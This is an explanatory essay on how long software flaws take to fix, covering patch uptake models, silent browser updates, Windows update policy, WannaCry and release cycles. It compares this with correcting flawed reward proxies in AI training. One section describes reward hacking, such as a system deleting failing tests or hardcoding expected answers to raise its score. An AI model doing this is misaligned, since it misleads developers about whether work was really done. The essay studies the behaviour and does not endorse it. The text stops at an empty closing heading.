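# Automatic updates, rapid release cycles and the time it takes to correct a flaw

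## What correction time is and what it consists of

Nearly all software ships with flaws, and vendors keep fixing them for years after customers have installed it. Correction time is the time from when anyone first discovers a flaw to when a fix is in effect in the place where someone could exploit the flaw. It was once almost unavoidably long, because customers had to hear about a fix, fetch it and install it by hand. Over the past two decades, vendors have shortened it with automatic updates, more frequent releases and fixes on their own servers. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They train those systems against automatic scores, which also contain mistakes that a system can end up exploiting during training.

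### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a program for viewing photographs is installed on a million computers. It reads each picture's width from the file and uses it without checking it. On 1 March a criminal notices that a file with a false width makes the program overwrite memory it shouldn't, and that he can use this to run commands. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. A week later he has a picture file that takes over any computer whose owner opens it in the program. That file is an exploit, a working way of using a vulnerability, and he starts mailing it to people. The vendor doesn't know about the flaw. It is now a zero-day, meaning that attackers are exploiting it before a patch exists.

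On 20 March a security firm finds the file on a client's machine and tells the vendor. The vendor's developers write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Their first attempt breaks panoramic pictures, but the second works, and they finish on 30 March. The vendor ships it with the monthly update on 9 April. The flaw is then an n-day, meaning that its fix is public but not every machine has it. An n-day can be easier to attack than a zero-day, since anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. One owner's laptop downloads and installs the update on 12 April. But she has had the viewer open for weeks, and it keeps running the old code until she restarts it on 17 April. Her correction time is 47 days and has five stages.

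| Stage | What happens | In the example | Who controls its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone who can fix the flaw learns of it | 1–20 March (19 days) | The vendor in part, through testing and handling of reports; otherwise whoever found it first |
| Repair | Developers write and test a patch | 20–30 March (10 days) | The vendor |
| Release | The finished patch waits for publication | 30 March–9 April (10 days) | The vendor |
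| Delivery | The patch reaches the machine and installs | 9–12 April (3 days) | The user, or the vendor where updates install themselves |
| Activation | The machine starts running the repaired code | 12–17 April (5 days) | Usually the user, who has to restart something |

The last two rows depend on who runs the software. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from the disclosure coordination centre CERT/CC, distinguishes software that customers deploy themselves from hosted software. The vendor deploys hosted software itself, so it can deploy a fix as soon as the fix is finished. For the photo viewer, the vendor's direct control ends on 9 April.

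Correction time for the same flaw differs from person to person. The owner's was 47 days, and her neighbour, who never restarts anything, has a longer one. CERT/CC first modelled deployment as a single yes or no for each flaw, but its later *CVD Case State Model Introduction* allows a separate value for each deployer.

### What the records cover

Almost nobody can measure correction time from its true start. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected the public, dated records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them and a discovery date for under 10%, and nearly all of those discovery dates show only when one Linux distributor, Red Hat, heard of the problem. They could not find the date on which someone told the vendor for any of the vulnerabilities. Most published figures therefore start at public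 disclosure and leave out the time before it, which can be long. They cite an older study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, in which the attacks had run for an average of 312 days before the flaws were disclosed.

The choice of starting date affects the result even when the dates are available. *Aftershock* (2026) tracks fixes from the Linux kernel, the core of Android, into the separate versions that others maintain downstream. When time is counted from the original fix, 397 pairings of a flaw with a downstream version had a period of exposure, compared with 188 when it is counted from public disclosure.

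Repair is better documented, at least for open-source projects with public bug reports. In *Talos*, Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017) examined five such programs and found that developers patched 43.4% of the vulnerabilities within a week of disclosure but took more than 30 days to patch 33.3%. Most of the effort went into getting the patch right. Of 21 vulnerabilities with usable bug reports, nine needed two to six attempts, and in one case the last attempt came 96 days after the first.

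A finished patch can help attackers if its code is public before the update ships. The time between a fix appearing in public source code and reaching users is called the patch gap. Firefox had such a gap because its developers used to place security fixes in a public repository before release. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, trained a simple classifier to pick out the changes most likely to be security fixes. An attacker who read its top two suggestions each day would have gained 148 days of vulnerability over a 229-day period.

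Large studies have measured delivery, but very few have measured activation. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs across 8.4 million computers. They measured the time until the patch was on the disk and did not try to find out when the user restarted the program. Their figures are among the most complete for that period, but they exclude the activation stage.

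### Exposure: counting machines as well as days

On 17 April one laptop is safe, but several hundred thousand others may still be vulnerable, and the criminal can keep mailing his picture to all of them. Exposure depends on both the date of the fix and how many machines remain unpatched each day, so a useful unit is the machine-day, which is one vulnerable machine for one day.

Let S(t) stand for the share of machines still unpatched t days after release. The simplest model assumes that every unpatched machine has the same small chance b of getting the patch on any given day, however long it has already waited. The unpatched share then decays exponentially:

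S(t) = exp(−bt)

Half the machines have the patch after ln 2 / b days, the half-life. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use this curve with b = 1/144 per day, which they derive from the data of Nappa and colleagues. With that value, the half-life is about 100 days, and 8% of machines are still unpatched after a year.

The area under the curve is 1/b, so the average machine waits 144 days after release. If d days pass between discovery and release, total exposure per machine comes to

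d + 1/b

For the photo viewer, d is 39 days, and with the same b each machine contributes 183 machine-days. Writing the patch instantly would have saved 10 of those, about 5%, while doubling the daily chance of installation would have saved 72, or 39%. Lohn and Jackson also find that installing patches five times faster helps more than writing them quickly, using a fuller model that includes the time attackers need to write an exploit. In their model, the share of machines open to attack peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. The model covers only the minority of vulnerabilities that become public before a patch exists, and they offer its numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers because it depends only on installation taking much longer than repair.

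The model's weakness is that it uses a single b, while real populations are mixtures of fast and slow machines. If 80% of machines patch with a half-life of 5 days, 15% with a half-life of 100 days, and 5% never, half of the population has the patch within about a week. A pure exponential with that half-life would leave 5% unpatched after a month and practically none after a year, but the mixture leaves 18% and 6%. The curve flattens because the fast machines are patched early, and most of those left are slow or unreachable.

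In practice, patching slows down more than an exponential curve would predict. For Microsoft Word, Nappa and colleagues put the typical time to patch half the vulnerable machines at 79 days. An exponential with that half-life reaches 90% after 262 days, but the measured figure was 799 days, and only half of Word's groups of vulnerabilities reached 90% during the study. Browser updates slow in a similar way. Barth and colleagues report that Firefox updates slowed after about ten days and levelled off near 80%.

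Some of the reasons are mundane. People forget that they have a second copy of a program. A printer driver installs an old version of Adobe Reader so that the owner can read the manual. Someone starts a virtual machine (a whole computer saved as a file) that was saved before the patch. A machine can also become vulnerable again when its owner reinstalls an old version, which the exponential model rules out. The residue is larger still in shared code. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) examined libraries that Java programmers reuse in one another's work and found that every dependent library had moved to a safe version for only about 9% of vulnerabilities.

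A floor changes the arithmetic. If a share c of machines never gets the patch, then

S(t) = c + (1 − c) exp(−bt)

and the area under the curve has no limit. Each further day adds c machine-days per machine for as long as those machines stay in use. The population as a whole then has no finite correction time, and the sensible figures to report are the time to 50%, the time to 90% and the height of the floor.

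### Proxies, rewards and how they go wrong

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants. Companies that recommend videos and articles online want their visitors to spend their time well, but that is hard to measure, so their ranking software counts clicks and viewing time. This works well enough until publishers learn that clicks decide what people see. They then write headlines that draw clicks whatever the content, and the count rises while visitors are no better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give recommendation systems as perhaps the clearest case of harm from a mismatch between proxy and goal. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its goal once people optimise for it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, observed it in a wide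 range of simulated tasks, where optimising an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point often made performance on the true objective worse.

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For many tasks nobody can write down the scoring rule, so developers train a reward model to score the system's outputs. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The reward model therefore approximates the judges' choices, which themselves approximate what is good. For example, if tired judges favour long answers, the reward model will learn to score long answers higher.

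Other tasks can be checked automatically. A training environment consists of the tasks, tools and automatic graders that an AI system practises with during reinforcement learning. A programming environment might contain a few thousand broken programs, a workspace for editing them, and a set of tests that each repair must pass to count. The tests are also software and have bugs of their own.

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In programming, for example, a system might delete the failing test, or write code that returns the expected answers without computing them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses R for the reward the designers intend and R̂ for the proxy that training optimises. Reward hacking raises R̂ without a matching rise in R. Developers can't measure R directly, so they estimate it with expert review or with tests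 written independently of the grader, though these methods also have faults.

### The argument under examination

No one expects a perfect proxy, but one hopeful argument is that if developers notice and fix a flawed proxy soon after a system starts to exploit it, the gap between the proxy and the goal stays small. Correction time would then matter more than getting the proxy right at the outset.

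Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this mathematically. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and has limited resources to improve them, but the proxy includes only J of those features. Because improving one feature eventually means reducing another, a system that optimises a fixed proxy reduces the features that the proxy omits. Under fairly general conditions, the person ends up worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large margin. Suppose instead that the person replaces the proxy every δ units of time and the system changes the world at a speed below ε. The world then moves by at most εδ between revisions. Most states have a neighbourhood around them in which improving a well-chosen proxy also benefits the person, so every round leaves the person better off as long as εδ is small enough to keep the world inside that neighbourhood.

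The relevant quantity is therefore the system's optimisation speed multiplied by the correction delay. A developer who halves the time between revisions gains nothing if the system also becomes twice as fast at optimising.

The proof also makes generous assumptions. The system must not waste resources; without that condition, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result. It must not hinder the person's revisions. The person must also see the complete state of the world at every revision and know which features matter most at that moment. In software terms, detection is finished by the next revision and repair takes no time. The photo viewer's vendor needed 19 days for detection and 10 for repair, and would have needed longer if the security firm had missed the file.

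The mathematics shows that quick repair can work, but not whether people can be quick enough. Software patching is an example of such repair that has been measured for a long time. Vendors have spent two decades trying to close flaws on hundreds of millions of machines faster than attackers can use them, and the results vary enormously depending on who controls the last stages of repair.

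## Browsers and operating systems that update themselves

Google released its Chrome browser in 2008 with an updater that users could not turn off. Chrome used silent updates, which download and install in the background without asking the user. Other browsers of the time relied on users to approve each fix. The vendor controls the delivery of a silent update, but the update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser.

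### Chrome's updater, step by step

*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) describes Chrome's update system as it worked in April 2009. A separate program called Omaha ran on the user's computer even when Chrome was closed. Every five hours it checked Google's servers for a new version. The computer had to start the exchange because security equipment often blocks outside servers from contacting home machines. Checking at this interval could delay an update by up to five hours, which matters little compared with delays of weeks.

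Google could also slow a release down. For each version, its engineers set the probability that the servers would announce the update when a computer checked for one. This spread out the downloads. A computer checked about five times a day, so if the probability was one in ten, it had a 40% chance of receiving the update within a day and waited two days on average. This step matched the exponential model, because a computer still waiting for the update had the same chance of receiving it each day.

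When a check found a new version, Omaha downloaded and installed it while the user kept browsing. It didn't need administrator rights and didn't notify the user. The new version took effect the next time the user restarted Chrome.

Firefox also downloaded updates automatically by default, but the user had to accept each one and let the browser restart. Safari used Apple's general software updater, which checked once a day at most and usually left the user to start the installation. Opera checked once a week and then sent the user to its website to reinstall the browser, which took about ten decisions, including where to put the program and whether to accept the licence.

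### Four browsers in 2009

In mid-2008, 45.2% of people visiting Google's servers were using an out-of-date browser. To find out how much the update mechanism mattered, Duebendorfer and Frei used Google's server logs, which show the name and version that a browser sends with each request. They counted each browser once a day, using a cookie to remove repeat visits, and followed new releases for three weeks. They compared only minor versions within the same generation, such as Firefox 3.0.7 and 3.0.8, because people hesitate more to move to a new generation. They left out Internet Explorer because it sends only its major version number.

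The table gives their result for each browser, together with the half-life it implies and a later measurement by Nappa and colleagues.

| Browser | What the user had to do in 2009 | Share on the newest version after 21 days | Implied half-life | Time to patch half of vulnerable computers, from Nappa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restart at some point | 97% | 4 days | 15 days |
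| Firefox | Click once and let it restart | 85% | 8 days | 36 days |
| Safari | Start the installation, often with other updates | 53% | 19 days | 123 days |
| Opera | Install the browser again | 24% | 53 days | 228 days |

The half-lives come from the exponential model. If a share p has the update after 21 days, the half-life is

21 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

For Chrome, p is 0.97 and the result is 4.2 days.

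These figures match the browsers' order at three weeks but not their progress in the first week. Half-lives of 4 and 8 days would put Chrome ahead of Firefox by about 57% to 36% on day five, but Firefox led for the first five days. Duebendorfer and Frei attribute Firefox's early lead mainly to its frequent checks and its obtrusive prompt, which got people to restart at once. Firefox then levelled off and did not pass 85% within the three weeks.

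A model in which some users never update comes much closer. Suppose 15% of Firefox users never accept the prompt to update and the others have a half-life of 3 days, while all Chrome users have a half-life of 4 days. Firefox then leads for about five days, but after 21 days 84% of Firefox users and 97% of Chrome users have updated. Over 90 days, Firefox users average about 17 days of exposure per machine, and Chrome users about 6. The users who never update account for 13.5 of the 17 days. These values are illustrative, but they suggest that a prompt helps against an attack in the first few days, and that the users who ignore it matter far more after that.

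Although Chrome updated without asking for approval, 3% of its users still appeared to be running an old version. The main reason Duebendorfer and Frei give is that many people hadn't restarted their browser in three weeks, so the new version was on their disks but not in use. They suggested a discreet reminder to restart. Some computers in internet cafés and test laboratories start from a read-only image, which restores the old version every time. Firewalls blocked some updates, and a few users deleted the updater. Some of the 3% may not have been Chrome at all, since other tools can send an outdated Chrome version number.

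Safari 3.2.1 reached just 33% after three weeks, for a different reason. It would install only on a recent, fully updated Mac operating system, so no update mechanism could have delivered it to Macs without one. The 53% in the table is for the earlier version 3.1.1, which had no such requirement.

Duebendorfer worked for Google, which supplied the logs and made Chrome, the top-ranked browser, and the paper recommends Google's updater to other vendors. The shares are the best that each browser achieved across its last four releases, so they overstate each browser's typical result. Chrome had only left beta testing in December 2008, and its early users were probably keener on new software than most. But Nappa and colleagues found the same ranking in records from the security company Symantec.

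### Copies in use and copies on disk

The two studies rank the browsers in the same order by update speed but differ on how long updates take. In Nappa and colleagues' measurements, updates for every browser took roughly four to six times as long to reach half its users as the 2009 shares imply. The gap widens as the share of updated machines rises. Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome updates took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable machines and 447 days to reach 95%, whereas Duebendorfer and Frei reported 97% for Chrome after three weeks.

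Most of the difference comes from what each study counted. A server log contains only browsers that somebody used that day, while Symantec's records also covered programs that people had installed and then mostly stopped using. A rarely opened copy of Chrome seldom appears in Google's logs, but it can stay vulnerable for a year.

The more relevant figure depends on the attack. A malicious website attacks the browser used to visit it, so the 2009 figures better reflect the risk from such a site. Other attacks can reach a forgotten copy of a program. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated one against a victim who has an up-to-date Flash plug-in in the browser but also an old installation of Adobe Air, a program for running web applications on the desktop. Air contains its own outdated copy of Flash. The attacker sends a video file that opens in a player running on Air, where the attacker can exploit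 the old flaw. In their data, half of the machines with the Flash plug-in also had Air.

They also compared versions of the same programs that updated silently with versions that needed the user's help. With silent updating, the time to patch half the machines fell from 97 days to 62 for Adobe Reader, from 158 to 107 for Flash and from 26 to 20 for Firefox. Across all the programs, it fell from 41 days to 27. Other things may have changed when the vendors switched, since this wasn't an experiment. Both overall figures are lower than the 45 days for all users, which shouldn't happen if they cover the same updates and machines. Still, patching was faster with silent updating for all three programs, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact number of days.

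Where users had to act, patching speed varied with the type of user. It took 247 days for half of all vulnerable Flash installations to be patched. On machines with tools that suggested the user was a security analyst, it took 51 days, though there were only 369 such machines in the whole study. News of an attack may also prompt people to patch. For one Flash vulnerability from April 2011, patching started quickly and then stalled. A surge of attacks began on 15 May, and a second wave of patching followed on 25 May, when 86% of machines were still vulnerable. That wave faded too, and the patch hadn't reached half of the machines when the study ended.

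### Later measurements

Some users still run old versions of software despite the spread of automatic updates. In *Who's left behind?*, Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020) sampled one in every 4,000 requests to a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages and files for others. They followed about 35,000 applications from April 2016 to January 2020. They measured the uptake of each version by counting everyone on that version or a later one, because many versions are replaced before most people have them.

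One version of Chrome for Android reached half of its users in 8 days, 75% in 81 days and 90% in 423 days. An exponential curve with the same half-life would have reached 90% in 27 days. Across all applications, 79% of versions eventually reached 90%, and half of those took more than 145 days. These figures are shares of requests, so heavy users count for more. Since the programs were all in use, forgotten copies can't fully explain the long tail that Nappa and colleagues found.

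The exception was Sony's PlayStation 4 games console. For 65% of its applications, 90% of use had moved to the new version within one day of release. Rula and colleagues think this is probably because the console can download updates while nobody is playing and many online games require the latest version. Players of those games therefore have to run the update as well as download it. Consoles that never go online don't appear in the logs, so the true share is lower, but those consoles are also harder to attack over the internet.

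Applications updated more slowly on Apple's desktop computers than on the other four platforms. Rula and colleagues suggest this is because the computers' owners had to agree before an update could download.

### Why people turn updates down

After an earlier browser study in 2008, many readers wrote to Duebendorfer and Frei to explain why they didn't update. Updates interrupted their work, sometimes with a prompt in the middle of a public presentation. Some made them wait with the browser closed. Others broke something or changed an interface they had been happy with, with no guarantee that they could go back.

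Later research has found much the same complaints. *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates* (Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens, 2024) reviews several studies in which people complained about forced restarts and unexpected changes to the screen. In one study, people ignored update messages 28% of the time. Some people thought the messages were fake, while others wanted to know what an update would change before accepting it, or to choose which programs were updated. Even professional system administrators were found to put off updates.

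Users can understand the risk and still have reasons to object to automatic updates. Vendors often package security fixes with new features, so anyone who wants the fix has to accept the other changes too. Users also notice immediately when an update causes problems, but they don't see the attacks that a good update prevents. It is reasonable for someone who has lost a morning to a failed update to wait before installing the next one.

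Better information may help a little. Tamanna and colleagues showed Windows users a risk score for delaying updates, along with details of the vulnerabilities, and found that significantly more of them said they were willing to update. These were survey answers, though, and users who say they are willing may still put off an update that means restarting the computer while they are working.

Some people don't install an update even when it is free and their device supports it. On 1 January 2020, 88.8% of requests from Apple's phones and tablets came from devices that could run the latest operating system, iOS 13, but only 76% came from devices running it. Rula and colleagues attribute the gap of 12.8 percentage points to user fatigue, although it's impossible to tell from the logs who refused the update and who hadn't got round to it.

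### Windows makes updates compulsory

Microsoft made Windows updates compulsory in stages. Windows has had an automatic update service since Windows 98, and in October 2003 the company began releasing security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Windows XP let its owner choose among four settings: install updates automatically, which Microsoft recommended; download them and ask before installing; announce them without downloading; or do nothing.

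Microsoft greatly increased patching among Windows users by turning on automatic updates by default. Nappa and colleagues cite a study of 300 million Windows Update users by Christos Gkantsidis and others. Before the change, fewer than 5% of users had every earlier patch. Afterwards 90% did, and 80% received a new patch within 24 hours. The figures leave out computers whose owners or administrators had switched the service off, which are the most likely to be vulnerable.

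Windows 10, released in July 2015, took away most of the choice users still had over updates. Home edition users could choose when to restart but had no setting to refuse updates. Businesses kept more control, and many continued to send patches to their machines from their own servers on their own schedule.

### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a vulnerability in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it that the US National Security Agency had developed. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using that exploit to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It encrypted the files on each machine and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

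The fix had been available for 59 days when the attack began. Nappa and colleagues give a patching half-life of 45 days for ordinary users across their ten programs. At that rate, about 40% of machines would still have been vulnerable. With the 4-day half-life of the 2009 Chrome figures, almost none would have been, apart from the machines that never update.

When the security company Kaspersky counted WannaCry infections a week after the outbreak, about 98% of the infected machines ran Windows 7. Microsoft was still patching Windows 7, so nearly all the infected machines could have had the March fix, which would have blocked the route WannaCry used to spread. Hardly any ran Windows XP, which early reports had blamed. Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014 and published an emergency patch for it after the outbreak started.

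WannaCry shows the value of having the patch installed, but it is weaker evidence for making updates compulsory. Windows 10 machines escaped, but Microsoft found that the exploit code worked only against Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older systems, so an unpatched Windows 10 machine would probably have escaped too.

### Pausing updates in 2026

Complaints about forced updates continued for a decade. Until this year, the owner of a Windows 11 computer could pause updates for five weeks at most. Windows Latest's *Microsoft says you should pause Windows 11 Updates* (2026) explains that the system would then try to download the latest patches and wouldn't allow another pause. The "Shut down" button could also install updates. Windows Latest's *Tested* (2026) describes pausing updates before a trip and clicking "Shut down", after which Windows started installing an update that had been pending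 for a while. Compulsory updates could also make setting up a new computer take close to an hour.

Faulty updates made the policy harder to defend. In January 2026 an update stopped some computers from restarting properly. Sims reports in *Windows Insiders can now pause updates indefinitely, in 35-day increments* that Microsoft's emergency fix then needed a second emergency fix to correct it. People also remembered the defective update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows machines at once in July 2024.

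In April 2026, after reading more than 7,600 pieces of feedback, Microsoft began giving Windows 11 users more control over updates, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft gives Windows 11 users total control over Windows updates* (2026). Testers first got a calendar for pausing updates, a way to skip them when setting up a new computer, and power buttons that install updates only when the user chooses. Microsoft also said it would combine different kinds of update, aiming for one restart a month. The pause controls reached the general public with the monthly update of 14 July, according to Endicott's *Windows 11 finally lets you pause updates forever (with a catch)* (2026).

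The owner of a Windows computer can now pause updates for up to 35 days from the current date, according to Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows*. The owner can extend the pause as often as they like, but each new end date must fall within 35 days of the day it is set. Unless the owner extends it, updates resume when the pause ends.

The WannaCry outbreak of 12 May 2017 illustrates the risk. Someone who paused updates on 14 March under the old five-week limit would have received the fix after 18 April, more than three weeks before the outbreak. Under the new rules, a single extension could have delayed it until 23 May, eleven days after the outbreak.

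The expiry date still protects people who forget. A Windows XP owner who switched updates off once could stay unpatched for years, whereas owners now have to renew the pause at least every 35 days. Microsoft has given up the power to overrule someone determined to refuse updates, but it has kept the more useful part of compulsory updating, which is that computers get patched when their owners do nothing. It isn't yet clear how many people will keep extending the pause.

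No update setting can keep a system current once the vendor stops writing patches. Microsoft ended general support for Windows 10, the version that made updates compulsory, on 14 October 2025.

### Hotpatching: fixes without a restart

After a silent update installs, the last delay is activating it, which on Windows has usually meant restarting the computer. An ordinary update replaces only the files on disk, not the code that running programs have already loaded into memory. Hotpatching also loads a corrected version of the faulty function into memory and redirects the running program to it, so the fix takes effect as soon as it installs.

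Microsoft has offered hotpatch updates, which take effect without a restart, for computers that organisations manage since about spring 2025. In May 2026 they became the default in Windows Autopatch, its service for automating updates across an organisation. Hotpatching removes the wait for a restart. Administrators typically allow three to five days after installation before they force one, according to Tulip (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*.

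Tulip reports that four companies, each with between 30,000 and 70,000 devices, reached 90% of their machines in half the previous time without changing any of their policies. The figure comes from the vendor, Microsoft, which picked the companies, doesn't name them, and reports no comparison with similar companies that kept restarting. The claim is still plausible. If removing the wait for a restart halves the total time, the wait must have made up half of it, and a wait of three to five days would imply a previous total of six to ten days, which is believable for a well-run company. An organisation that takes two months to approve a patch would save the same few days, but they would be a small part of its total.

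Hotpatching still requires a restart every quarter, when Microsoft issues the baseline update that hotpatches build on. A computer that has missed the latest baseline has to install it first. The computer also needs a recent version of Windows 11 and certain security features. Administrators can opt out for a group of machines or for the whole organisation, and some were wary. One who commented under Tulip's announcement had tried hotpatching on a Panasonic tablet, where the update failed to install. With more than 10 million devices enrolled, one failure is weak evidence about reliability, but an administrator who has seen it happen may well decide to opt out.

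## How often vendors release and how cautiously they roll out

A silent updater can install only what the vendor has released. The photo viewer's finished patch, for example, waited ten days for the monthly update. Vendors also decide how many machines receive a release on its first day. Sending it to everyone at once gets the fix out soonest, but a faulty update can then break every machine.

### Half a cycle of waiting

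A release cycle is the fixed interval at which a vendor ships new versions. If the cycle lasts C days and developers finish a fix at a random moment within it, the fix waits between 0 and C days for the next release. Every wait in that range is equally likely, so the average is C/2 days.

How much users gain from a shorter cycle depends on how fast they install updates. The table shows the average wait for a release plus the average time machines then take to install it. In the fast population, half the machines have the update after 4 days, as the 2009 figures for Chrome imply, and the average machine takes 5.8 days. In the slow population, the average is 144 days, the value that Lohn and Jackson used.

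| Time between releases | Average wait for release | Wait plus installation, fast population | Wait plus installation, slow population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 21 days | 26.8 days | 165 days |
| Four weeks | 14 days | 19.8 days | 158 days |
| Two weeks | 7 days | 12.8 days | 151 days |
| One week | 3.5 days | 9.3 days | 147.5 days |

Going from six-week to weekly releases cuts the total by 65% in the fast population and by 11% in the slow one. A vendor whose customers take months to install updates therefore gains little by releasing every week.

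These averages don't apply to emergencies. When someone is already exploiting a flaw in Chrome, Google ships the fix in an unscheduled update as soon as it can.

### Chrome's schedule since 2010

Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project whose code anyone can read. A security fix goes into that public code first. Engineers then test it and copy it into the version that users have (backporting), and it waits for the next update. The patch gap is the time between the fix appearing in the public code and the release of that update.

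In 2010, Google began releasing a new version of Chrome every six weeks, and in 2021 it shortened the cycle to four. By then it was already shipping security fixes between versions. According to Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023), the patch gap fell from an average of 35 days to around 15 after updates began going out every two weeks with Chrome 77. In August 2023, with Chrome 116, the company moved to weekly updates, which it said would deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average. The average wait for the next update is half the interval between updates, so it would fall from 7 days to 3.5.

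The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the rest of the patch gap. If fixes used to wait for a six-week release, the average wait was 21 of the 35 days, which leaves 14 for testing and backporting. With updates every two weeks, the average wait is 7 of the 15 days, which leaves 8. Testing and backporting therefore seem to have become faster too, unless the older schedule was less regular than this assumes. Weekly updates should bring the gap to about 11.5 days, though Google hasn't published a measured figure. Even daily releases would save only about three more days, because most of the remaining gap is testing and backporting.

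On 8 September 2026, Chrome moved to a new version every two weeks, starting with Chrome 153 on desktop computers, Android and iOS. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, present this as a gain for security as well as for features. The gain is small for urgent fixes. Chrome already had weekly updates and still does, so the average wait for a backported fix stays at 3.5 days. Brinkmann (2026), in *Mozilla moves Firefox to a 2-week release cycle in September*, points out that Chrome won't have more releases, but its main version number will rise twice as fast.

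Fixes that nobody backports gain more from the new schedule. Such a fix has to wait until engineers next split off a copy of the code to prepare a new version, and then until that version is ready. Preparation took 29 days under the old schedule and takes 22 under the new one, according to the dates in Mason and Ravichandran (2026), *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*. The wait for the next split averages half a cycle, so the average total wait falls from 43 days to 29. Half of the 14-day saving comes from the shorter cycle and half from the shorter preparation.

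Google cut that week of preparation from the period before engineers settle the final code, shortening the period from 15 days to 8. It did not change the last two weeks, including the 13 days in which some users receive an early release. Each version should also contain fewer changes, so engineers should find the cause of a new fault more quickly.

Mason and Ravichandran give another reason for the change: AI tools and outside researchers are now producing more patches, and shorter cycles make them easier to manage. This is plausible, since backporting is easier when the released code is closer to the code in development, but they don't provide measurements of the effect. Companies that can't keep up with a two-week cycle can stay on the Extended Stable version, which changes every eight weeks.

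### Firefox and the cost of irregular releases

Firefox similarly moved to a four-week release cycle in early 2020, under a plan Mozilla announced in *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019). Between main versions it also ships dot releases, which are smaller updates such as 150.0.1. Until this spring, Mozilla scheduled one dot release in the middle of each cycle and added others when something went wrong. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, explained that finished fixes could still wait for weeks and that the extra releases came unpredictably. From May, Mozilla planned a slot for a dot release in every week without a main version, which release managers could skip if there was no good reason to ship one.

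Irregular releases lengthen the average wait because more fixes fall into the long gaps. If the gaps between releases are g₁, g₂ and so on, a fix that developers finish at a random moment waits on average

(g₁² + g₂² + …) / 2(g₁ + g₂ + …)

If a vendor makes four releases at equal intervals in 28 days, a finished fix waits an average of 3.5 days for the next one. If the gaps are instead 2, 3, 9 and 14 days, the average wait rises to 5.2 days. This calculation assumes that release dates are unrelated to when fixes are ready, so it overstates the wait for a fix that prompted its own emergency release.

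Firefox then moved to a two-week cycle with Firefox 155 on 1 September 2026. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) mentions up to six dot releases for Firefox 152 and says there should be fewer under the new schedule, so the effect on security fixes is hard to predict. A fix that would have waited for the next main version now waits 7 days on average instead of 14. But if Mozilla stops making weekly dot releases, a fix that would have gone into one could wait 7 days on average instead of 3.5. Mozilla can still make a dot release for anything urgent.

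Frequent releases add work for the people who support users. Questions to Mozilla's support forum rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a release, mostly about moved buttons, lost data and crashes. With a release every 28 days, those busy periods cover 36% of the time, and with one every 14 days they would cover 71%. Smaller releases may each prompt fewer questions, but Mozilla says it is worried about volunteers burning out. it-daily's *Mozilla Accelerates Firefox Release Cycle to Two Weeks* (2026) reports that the company is treating the two-week cycle as an experiment and that unfinished features can move to the next version.

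### The case for one day a month

Microsoft used to release patches whenever they were ready. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) explains that the sporadic releases made it hard for organisations to deploy important patches in time. The company moved to a weekly schedule and then to a monthly one. Better timing had been customers' top request, according to Microsoft's *10 years of Update Tuesdays* (2013).

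An administrator of 5,000 computers has to check that a patch doesn't break the payroll program, schedule restarts, and have staff ready in case something fails. If patches arrive on five unpredictable days in a month, she may have to do this five times. With a fixed day, she can prepare and test everything together. A monthly schedule delays a finished fix by about 15 days on average, but it could still shorten the total time to correct a flaw if she installs patches two weeks after release instead of two months as a result.

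Whether it is safe to hold a patch for a scheduled release depends on who knows about the flaw. In *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*, White and Irwin examine the arguments that schedules improve patch quality and planning, and they separately consider flaws that are reported privately to the vendor and announced along with the patch. While a flaw stays private, most attackers can't use it. The release alerts them, so it helps if defenders are ready that day. If the flaw is already public, every day of waiting leaves customers exposed to people who know about it.

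Private reporting doesn't protect Chrome as well as it protects Windows. Microsoft keeps most Windows code private, so attackers usually can't see a finished fix until it ships. Chrome fixes appear in public code well before release, so a monthly schedule would give attackers about two weeks on average to study each one.

Home browser users also gain little from a fixed release day, since people who aren't testing or scheduling updates don't need to know the date in advance. Duebendorfer and Frei recommended silent updates so that people wouldn't have to manage updates themselves. If the average machine installs a browser update in 5.8 days, a monthly schedule would add a 15-day wait and more than triple the total. A slower version makes sense for companies with their own web programs because they have more to test.

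### AI tools and the flood of fixes in 2026

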